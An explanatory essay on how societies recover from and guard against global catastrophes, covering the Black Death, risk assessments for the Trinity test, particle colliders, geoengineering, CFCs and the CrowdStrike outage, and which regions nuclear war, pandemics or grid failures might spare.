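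Governments kept functioning to a surprising degree. England lost about 55 percent of its people, yet its rulers imposed a strict limit on wages in 1349, while the plague was still spreading, and the limit held for most of the next decade. England and France stopped fighting each other in 1347 but were campaigning seriously again by 1355.

At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities before the plague. During it, people killed or drove out half of these communities, often because they blamed Jews for the disease. Cities where this happened grew 30 percent more slowly per century than cities that protected their Jewish residents. Many of the victims were merchants, bankers and doctors.

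How long recovery took depends on what one counts. On average, as the same three economists report in *Pandemics and Cities* (2020), Europe's cities regained their populations within two centuries. Some were much quicker. Barcelona took five years and Venice 25, while Winchester never recovered. (For Florence, Jedwab and colleagues give 30 years in one place and "many centuries" in another, which shows how uncertain medieval figures can be.)

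The cities recovered mainly because people moved in from the countryside. In most of them, deaths exceeded births even in normal times. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500. These losses were more common in counties where fewer people had died, because villagers there could earn more by moving to places where more had died. England as a whole still had only around three million people in 1500, down from around five million in 1300, partly because the plague kept coming back.

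Cities were so small that migrants could refill them while the countryside stayed half empty. If 10 percent of people live in cities and a plague kills 40 percent everywhere, about 7 percent of rural survivors have to move to bring the cities back to their old size. If half of all people live in cities, as they now do, two-thirds of rural survivors would have to move, leaving few people to farm. A modern population would have to recover through births, which takes much longer.

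After the plague, crops at first rotted in the fields, building stopped, and real wages in England fell by about 20 percent in two years. Later, each worker had more land and equipment, and both wages and output per person rose in England and northern Italy. In Spain, which had been short of people even before the plague, output per person declined. Serfdom, under which peasants could not leave their lord's land, changed more than any other institution. It gradually disappeared in western Europe as lords competed for scarce workers.

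The European evidence largely shows that societies do not always need an unaffected region to recover from a disaster. A disaster can reach almost every town on a continent and kill two people in five, and the survivors can still keep governments, farms and trades going.

The plague in medieval Europe killed people but left houses, tools, animals and fields intact. Fewer people needed them, and most of the survivors were farmers who knew how to use them. The bombing of Japan did nearly the opposite. It destroyed half the buildings in the target cities but killed few of the residents in most of them, and the survivors could draw on undamaged places to rebuild. Neither case shows what happens when a disaster destroys both people and the things they depend on, everywhere at once.

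After the plague, survivors in western Europe, where rain watered the crops, could abandon the worst land and live better on the rest. Egyptian farmers depended on irrigation works that needed about the same amount of maintenance however many people survived. According to research by Stuart Borsch that Jedwab and colleagues describe, the works fell into disrepair, floods followed and harvests shrank. Some farmers on poor land turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Real wages in Cairo fell for about a century while they rose in England. Modern cities also need constant upkeep of their power grids, waterworks and ports, so Egypt may be a better guide than England to how they would fare after losing 40 percent of their people.

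## How earlier worldwide technologies were checked, and what failed

A society doesn't need to recover from a technology if people find its fault before it does much damage. Several times, people have gone ahead with something that could harm the whole world, or that some of them feared could. They couldn't test it on another planet first, so they relied on calculations, similar events in nature, or noticing the harm early enough to stop.

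### The first nuclear explosion

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs, Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for its nuclei to fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton remembered that the two men decided they needed more experiments to rule it out.

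Physicists could not settle the question with a small explosion, because only a nuclear bomb would make the air hot enough. They could in principle test one part of the problem by firing nitrogen nuclei at each other in an accelerator and counting how often the nuclei fused. Nobody had made that measurement by the time of the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945.

Physicists relied on a calculation in place of the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in a secret report the year after the explosion, though Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, always said they had settled the matter beforehand. The report compares how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose it, because a reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The air loses energy when nuclei pass some of theirs to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape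 because air is transparent to them.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed that nuclei react about as often as their size allows and that each reaction releases the most energy possible. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter. But to heat enough air to the most worrying temperatures, a bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms.

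Scientists at Oak Ridge made the missing measurement in the early 1950s, with an accelerator they built for the purpose. By then the worry had returned, because hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. The team found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed, so the margin of safety was bigger than anyone had claimed. Alexander Zucker, a member of the team, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data mattered.

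The best-known estimate of the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the air and sea, three in a million, has no calculation behind it. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Compton. According to Nautilus's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance was below three in a million, and Buck reported that it came out slightly lower. Later writers have changed the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, and a historian in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* gives three in ten million, both roughly a tenth of the figure in Buck's article.

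In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent looked for the source of Compton's figure. He points out that the report on ignition contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. It describes a spreading reaction as unreasonable to expect, mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. Bethe gave two explanations of the figure that don't fit together well. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head". Kent finds it telling that Compton, who lived until 1962, never corrected Buck's article, which portrayed him as willing to risk everyone's lives.

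If Compton did mean it, he was accepting a three in a million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. He also told Buck that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, so he evidently thought of three in a million as no real risk. Bethe thought there was no risk. He told Horgan that at Trinity he worried only that the device that started the chain reaction, which he had helped to design, would fail.

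Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but nuclear physicists badly underestimated the power of a later bomb. On 1 March 1954, American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test, expecting a yield of four to eight megatons, and got fifteen. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

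The difference between the two calculations matters for any untested technology. The physicists who studied the risk of igniting the atmosphere knew which reaction to fear but not its rate, so they could protect themselves by assuming a very high one. The Castle Bravo calculation left out a reaction entirely, so more pessimistic assumptions about the included reactions would not have helped.

### Particle colliders

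Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study the fragments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical "strange matter". A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think that no such strangelet exists, or that RHIC could not make one if it did. But colliders explore conditions where theory is uncertain, so physicists wanted evidence that relied on theory as little as possible.

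Physicists found evidence that colliders were safe in cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars at very high energies. Similar collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years, often at energies far above those of any human machine. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived for 4.5 billion years. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same argument in 1983 against the fear that a collider might make empty space decay.

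A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave fragments that move slowly enough to be dangerous. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and eventually end up inside new stars, which they would destroy. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this, Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was at most two in a billion per year, or two in 100 million over its planned ten years.

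They called the bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent noticed that this does not follow. At a risk of two in a billion a year, the expected number of disasters in 500 million years is one, which means a 63 percent chance that the planet is destroyed at some point in that time. A separate group advising Brookhaven had written that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

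Kent compared the bounds with the risks people accept elsewhere. With six billion people alive, a two in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste limit the chance of an accident that might kill five people to about one in a million per year. An equally strict limit for an accident that would kill six billion would be about one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) per year. Kent roughly estimated that counting future generations as well would make the limit ten million times stricter.

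Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who had derived the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply its probability by the world's population. His objection is fair if he meant that the figure of 120 deaths is not a forecast, and Kent himself stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But Kent was criticising the claim that the bound was reassuring by itself, and he seems clearly right about that. After his criticism, the Brookhaven advisers withdrew their comforting remarks and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version of their report. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) also describes how the astronomical evidence could fail to rule out strangelets with sufficiently unlucky properties.

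### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent mostly took the calculated bounds at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general objection. When scientists report that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, they have really worked out its chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

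P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 10⁻³ chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 10⁻⁴. The possibility of error contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, so the total risk is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated risk. Nearly all the danger comes from a possible mistake, so lowering the stated risk further would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who assessed the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that he had overlooked something would make that figure of little use.

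Mistakes are common enough to matter in a safety calculation. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong. The strangelet calculation had about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

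The safety case for the RHIC collider had a flaw that experts missed during the machine's first five years of operation. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that the case ignored observer selection, which can make the past look too safe to those who survived it. They corrected the argument with data on when planets formed and put the yearly risk below one in a trillion, which made the collider look safer than before.

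The hardest number to supply is the risk if the argument is wrong, and the result depends on it heavily.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk, with a stated risk of 10⁻⁹ and a 10⁻³ chance of error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Ord and colleagues use the first row as their example. In the last two rows, the chance of a mistake hardly matters. Most physicists would probably choose a row near the bottom, because a flaw in a proof of safety is not a reason to expect disaster. The strangelet scenario requires several unlikely things to be true together, and they would still be unlikely if someone found an arithmetic error in the calculation about exploding stars. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody should assume such a low figure without an argument for it. That is fair, but the high figures need an argument just as much. The formula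 shows where a mistake in the argument could greatly change a stated risk, but it doesn't establish how big the true risk is.

It also suggests a remedy, using several independent arguments. For the LHC, where people feared that a tiny black hole might swallow the Earth, Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three. Several physical theories predict that black holes of that size would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays create, and if they were dangerous, it would already have been destroyed. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

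If each of the three arguments had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a billion. They probably aren't fully independent, since the same physicists wrote them and they share some background theory, so a common cause could make them fail together. In 2008, Ord and colleagues thought that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question, and suggested that people from outside physics help assess the risk.

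Both colliders went ahead, and neither has done any harm. Twenty-five years without a disaster would by themselves show only that the yearly risk is below about 11 percent. People's confidence in colliders comes almost entirely from theory and astronomical observations.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering also has a natural trial, and it is much better recorded. The most studied method would spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze of droplets that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Volcanoes do the same. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and in 1992 the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. The Asian monsoon was also much weaker that summer, and the stratosphere lost some of its ozone. Most of the haze fell out of the stratosphere within a couple of years.

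People can test equipment for adding sulphur to the stratosphere on a small scale, for instance by flying a nozzle there and measuring the droplets that form in the first hours. In 2010, some climate scientists argued that such tests could never answer the most important questions. A long programme would have to keep adding sulphur to air that already contained droplets. In theory, the existing droplets would grow larger than those from a volcanic eruption and reflect less light for their weight, but nobody could check this without creating a large cloud. That cloud would spread across much of the world wherever the planes released the sulphur.

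Their other reason was that weather varies too much for a small test to show an effect. In 2009, the Sarychev volcano in Russia released about two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and scientists could not detect any effect on the climate. A test would therefore need a large dose, perhaps five million tonnes a year, for a decade or so. In some simulations, that dose reduces the summer rains on which more than two billion people in Africa and Asia depend. A test of that size would be hard to distinguish from full deployment. Stopping it would also be risky, because the warming that the haze had held back would arrive much faster than it would have without the haze.

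MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, used a climate model to check the claim. They proposed a smaller dose of the haze, switched on and off every few years. Scientists would look for changes in the climate that followed the same pattern, which would help them separate the effects of the haze from the weather and from gradual warming. Because there is no second world to use as a comparison group, they would compare the world with the haze to the same world a few years earlier or later, much as a doctor might give one patient a drug and a placebo in alternate months.

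In simulations of solar geoengineering, a ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide let scientists be 90 percent confident that the temperature response was at most 1.5°C greater than their estimate. That limit is useful but loose, since a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the same model by only 2.2°C in about seventy years. Measuring the response to within 25 percent would take several decades and a stronger dose, and measuring the effect on rainfall in a single region would take longer still. A short test could not reveal effects that take a century to develop, such as changes in ocean circulation.

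The simulations also show why Pinatubo is an imperfect guide to the effects of a permanent haze. Land cools faster than the sea, and the temperature difference between them drives the monsoon, so a brief dimming disturbs rainfall more per degree of cooling than a long one. Over India, the simulated effect was about six times as large when sunlight rose and fell every two years as when it did so every 64 years. If that is right, the weak monsoon of 1992 exaggerates how much a permanent haze would weaken the monsoon. In other ways, Pinatubo may make the method look better than it is, because its haze cleared too soon for the droplets to keep growing or the oceans to respond fully.

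MacMynowski and colleagues refute the claim that only a full-strength test would be informative. But they accept that their test could fairly be called "sub-scale deployment", since it would dim the sun for everybody. They simulated it by reducing the sunlight in a climate model, so their results don't show how the droplets grow. Both groups think that the first informative test of the climate's response would be worldwide, but they differ over how weak it could be.

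Nobody has come close to such a test. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from the British parliament's research office, POST, describes small outdoor experiments as releasing between a kilogram and a tonne of material, if any. The British government has no plans to deploy solar radiation modification, but its research agency ARIA is funding five small outdoor experiments. Public opposition or conflicts of interest stopped other projects before they began. An intermediate experiment might release up to 1,000 tonnes. The Sarychev volcano released about 2,000 times that amount without any detectable effect.

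Funding and interest are growing faster than the experiments. POST puts worldwide research funding at about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, with more than $60 million from companies and philanthropists in 2025. No binding international agreement covers the research. Heatmap News reports in *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate, a few years after hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding of the field. Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) proposes 45 research activities that work backwards from the decision governments would face. She favours the research but writes that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

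### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the clearest example of a worldwide trial that went wrong and that people then stopped. The American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them around 1928 for refrigerators, which until then had used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 Midgley breathed in the new gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

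The demonstration was a sound test of the dangers he had in mind. CFCs are harmless in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over the years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of that light. Nobody could have discovered this by testing any number of refrigerators. In the early 1970s James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic, but at first saw no conceivable hazard in them.

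Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs in 1974 from laboratory chemistry. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while manufacturers argued that the theory was unproven. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Researchers had expected a slow loss of a few percent. Their models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter, much as the Castle Bravo calculations had left out the reactions of lithium-7. American satellites had recorded the same low ozone values, but the data-processing software flagged them as probable errors, and the scientists in charge had not yet confirmed them.

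Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first it required richer countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Governments strengthened it as evidence showed the damage was worse. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they set a deadline of 1996 for richer countries. Poorer countries had until 2010.

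In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone layer was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, when the midday summer sun in a city like Washington would burn fair skin in about five minutes. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, the real ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic recovery would come nearly eighty years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol because CFCs released decades ago are still in the air.

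Damage to the ozone layer was possible to correct for several reasons. It built up over decades, which left time to argue about it, and instruments could detect it long before it became a disaster. A few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies also had substitutes, or could develop them, so people did not have to give up refrigerators. Fossil fuels also cause harm slowly, but far more people produce and depend on them, and replacing them costs much more.

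The world avoided worse ozone loss from CFCs partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, observed in his Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine in place of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, yet companies could have sold refrigerators that used it after the same safety tests. Crutzen thought the world would then have faced an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

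Aaron Wildavsky could reasonably cite ozone as a success for learning from error. People released a chemical, found the fault and changed course, and hardly anyone would say that the world should have gone without refrigeration until somebody understood the stratosphere. But this success depended on the harm developing slowly. There was no unaffected region to help, and governments acted while the damage was still small enough for everyone to live normally.

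### The CrowdStrike update

Harm came quickly on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that watches computers for signs of attack. The software runs in the most privileged part of the operating system, so if it crashes, the whole machine crashes. Shortly after 04:00 GMT, the company sent customers a small file describing new patterns of attack. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

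CrowdStrike's tests of this kind of file missed the flaw every time. The file used a template with 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. In the tests, and in several files that the company released over the previous months, the last field contained a symbol meaning "anything matches", so the software never needed to look up the missing value. The July file was the first that required the software to look it up. More tests or releases like the earlier ones would not have revealed the flaw, because none of them used the 21st value.

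A staged deployment would have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's file. The company released new versions of its main program gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent files like this one to everybody at once, because a defence against a new attack is more useful the sooner it arrives. The crashes began within minutes, so if CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Afterwards it began releasing these files in stages as well, which leaves customers in the last stage open to a new attack for longer.

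CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the machines that had already crashed. In most cases somebody had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of its Windows customers' systems were running again.

The repair was that quick because nearly everything else still worked. The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, and computers running other operating systems were unaffected. Technicians could look up instructions on their phones, drive to the office and turn on the lights. It was as if one of the ten regions had failed and the others had repaired it. The event shows how fast a shared component can fail across many countries, but it gives little idea of how long repairs would take if the same fault had also stopped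 the phone networks and power stations that the technicians relied on.

### Omitted causes and missing records

When a technology surprised people, they had usually left something out altogether, as with lithium-7, the icy clouds and the 21st field. Careful testing did not reveal these omissions, because people designed the tests around dangers they had already thought of. A wide margin of safety protects against a wrong number in a calculation, as it did with nitrogen. An independent observation, such as the measurements in Antarctica, helped against an omission when people had enough time to act on it.

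None of the surprises caused harm that was both fast and worldwide. The ozone loss threatened everyone but developed over decades. The faulty update took effect within minutes, but on fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers. People had foreseen two possible disasters that would have been both fast and worldwide, the atmosphere igniting and a strangelet consuming the planet, but these turned out to be impossible or very nearly so. These cases show that people can catch a slow worldwide error and repair a fast partial one, but they include no recovery from an error that was both fast and total.

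A history of worldwide trials can include only those that left people alive to record them. Survival is still evidence of safety, as Thomas argues about volcanoes. But a handful of survived trials is weak evidence, and the five technologies have so little in common that it would be a mistake to treat them as repeated tests of the same risk.

The record also underrepresents cases that went well. Writers remember the trials that frightened people or went wrong, and rarely mention the many products that spread around the world without seriously harming anyone. Engineers must also have dropped some dangerous ideas at the design stage because their calculations showed a problem. Those would be the best examples of foresight working, but most of them probably never reached a journal or newspaper.

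## Which regions a global catastrophe would spare

Nobody has yet had to recover from a failure that was both fast and worldwide, so researchers can't tell from experience whether one would spare any region. They estimate this for each hazard from climate models, the record of recent pandemics and what they know about each country's imports.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroids, pandemics and the loss of electricity or digital systems, and concludes that no place on Earth is resilient to all of these catastrophes. This doesn't support the recovery claim, because a region only has to escape a nuclear war to send help after it, even if the same region would have done badly in a solar storm.

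### Nuclear war

Even a very large nuclear war would leave most people alive at first. The greater danger to countries far from the fighting is smoke. Bombs dropped on cities start fires, and intense enough fires carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, and winds spread it around the world. The ground below then stays darker and colder for years.

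In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how soot in the atmosphere would affect each country's food supply. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, then used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight to model maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the sea to model fisheries. Finally, they added up the calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

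| War | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

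In the largest war, farmland cools by almost 15°C at the worst point. (The world as a whole was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age.) Three or four years after the war, the world's crops provide about 90 percent fewer calories than usual.

The last column gives the results if countries stop trading food. Each country feeds as many of its own people as it can at a bare minimum, using half of the grain that normally goes to animals, and the rest get nothing. The modellers also calculated that there would be enough food for everyone after the 47-million-tonne war if people shared all food equally around the world, wasted none of it and ate all the crops they now feed to livestock. Whether 2.5 billion people starved would depend largely on whether countries with food shared it.

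The climate effects of a nuclear war can hurt distant countries more than the countries that fought it. After a war between India and Pakistan that put 47 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, Russia would have 89 percent less food than in 2010 and China 82 percent less, while India would have only 18 percent less. These figures leave out the damage from the bombs, which would be terrible in India. France would have 11 percent more food, because its people would be eating animal feed. Part of Europe might therefore be able to help after a war of this size, but after the largest war modelled, France would lose 99 percent of its food.

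Australia is the main exception in the largest war. Without trade, wheat would supply nearly half of Australians' calories, and in the model Australian wheat grows about as well in the cooler weather as it does now, or better. The result for Australia therefore depends on how accurately a single model simulates wheat.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The modellers did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or building greenhouses, which would save lives. They also assumed that farmers would still have fuel and fertilizer, and they ignored crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that a depleted ozone layer would let through. They ran the climate model only once for each war except the smallest, so some of the differences between countries may be due to random variation in the simulated weather.

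The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. They also compared the islands on other things a society needs, such as energy, manufacturing and political stability. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands also grow far more food than they need, but they have little industry. Iceland is a doubtful choice because it is so far north that it would cool severely.

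For New Zealand, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* gives cooling of up to 5°C and crop yield losses of 8 to 61 percent, depending on the war. Cooling of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and further south grain might not ripen at all. A country that lost 61 percent of all its food could still feed itself if it normally produced at least 2.6 times what its people ate. New Zealand exports most of its milk and meat, so there is a good chance it produces that much.

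### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

All of these estimates start from an assumed amount of soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about that amount. They largely agree that a great deal of soot there would cool the world.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) explains the split mainly by where the scientists work. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that the cooling would be severe, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have generally doubted it. Ross accepts that some of the criticism is sound, but he thinks the laboratories benefit from doubt, because striking first makes little sense for a country that would starve as a result. He may be right about the incentive, but people who want to abolish nuclear weapons have the opposite one, and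 neither motive is evidence about how high smoke rises.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the U.S. Congress ordered, endorses neither side. Its committee of scientists ran no models of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its task. The committee traced the chain of causes from the bombs to the famine and found that the uncertainty grows at every step. Nobody knows well how much burnable material a modern city contains, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, or how much of the rising soot would fall back in rain. Studies of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model. The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

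The committee also thought that countries would probably use about half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use them all. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. If soot is proportional to the number of warheads, the 2022 estimates imply that 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than in the modelled war that left 2.5 billion people without food. This is a rough estimate, because a warhead that hits a missile silo burns much less than one that hits a city. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the whole subject in 2027.

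A nuclear winter might leave billions of people in the Northern Hemisphere with nothing to eat, so the dispute over it matters greatly to them. It matters less to whether any region could feed itself. Because the models remain uncertain, the New Zealand crop study includes a scenario without a nuclear winter. New Zealand could probably feed itself in that scenario and in the cold ones, but in all of them it would lose many of the northern factories and refineries that supply it.

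### Eruptions and asteroids

Large eruptions also cool the world, and the hemisphere with the volcano usually cools more. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites an ice-core record in which 1,113 of 1,850 eruptions were in the Northern Hemisphere. The other 40 percent were in the south, so a southern refuge has much less of an advantage against volcanoes than against nuclear war, though the southern oceans would moderate the cooling. Eruptions can also weaken the monsoons, as Pinatubo did.

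A region unaffected by an eruption has helped feed others before. Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, erupted in 1815, and Europe's harvests failed the next year. According to Jehn and colleagues, only grain from Russia averted a famine.

Nobody can know in advance which regions an asteroid would spare, because it could land anywhere. An ocean impact might cause huge tsunamis, which would be worst for the islands and coasts that look safest from other hazards.

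### Pandemics

A disease needs someone to carry it across an ocean, so an island can keep it out by stopping arrivals. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, proposed ranking islands by how well they could preserve humanity in an extreme pandemic, so that governments would know where to invest in preparations. Their data were only illustrative, and they left open how to weight the criteria. They also wanted to know how the islanders would feel about being chosen.

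COVID-19 tested the idea almost at once. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners in March 2020 and did not fully reopen it until mid-2022. Fewer people than usual died there in 2020, partly because the restrictions also stopped influenza.

Jehn and colleagues report a similar pattern across many countries. Excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal times, were 65 per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more. In a country of five million people, roughly the population of New Zealand, that difference is about 8,400 deaths.

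Some of the difference probably has other causes. Places that chose elimination were often islands, and many had competent governments that people trusted. A place with few cases could also stick to the policy more easily than one where the virus was already widespread. But longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths only on islands, which fits the idea that the sea made the closures work. China and Western Australia kept the virus out for long periods, although neither is an island.

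New Zealand closed its border to people but not to goods, so ships kept bringing fuel, medicines and machinery. It could reopen without a large death toll mainly because most adults had been vaccinated by then. Countries where the virus was widespread had developed and made the vaccine, so the affected regions helped the one that had escaped, which is nearly the reverse of what the ten-region example assumed.

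COVID-19 was also a fairly mild test. It killed a small minority of those who caught it, so factories kept running. If a disease were so deadly that people refused to go to work, there might be nobody to make vaccines or load ships, and New Zealand would have to stay closed for as long as the disease lasted elsewhere. It would also have to close in time. In 2020 it already had cases when it shut the border, and it needed a strict lockdown to eliminate them. If people could spread a disease for months before they felt ill, it would reach most islands before they closed their borders. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, accept that even the best islands have weaknesses, though they think the pandemic supported their case.

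### Loss of electricity, shipping or computers

A severe solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack or a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could cut off electricity across a continent or more. Pumps, refrigerators and fertilizer plants would stop, though the fields themselves would at first be undamaged.

The regions that would cope best are quite different from those that would escape a pandemic. Farmers who use little fertilizer or pesticide would probably harvest about as much as before, according to research that Jehn and colleagues cite, so poor rural areas would lose less than rich ones. But smallholders' yields are already low, so they would have little to send anyone else. Old equipment can also be an advantage. When Russian attackers disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's electricity grid, the operators ran it by hand, which is harder with a more modern grid.

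New Zealand and Tasmania are among the safest places in a nuclear winter, but they are in the zones where solar storms do the most damage. So are Canada, Scandinavia and much of northern Europe. Experts disagree about how bad such a storm would be, from a manageable disruption to the loss of 10 or 15 percent of the world economy. A very large storm could reach most countries, though not all at once, because the Earth turns.

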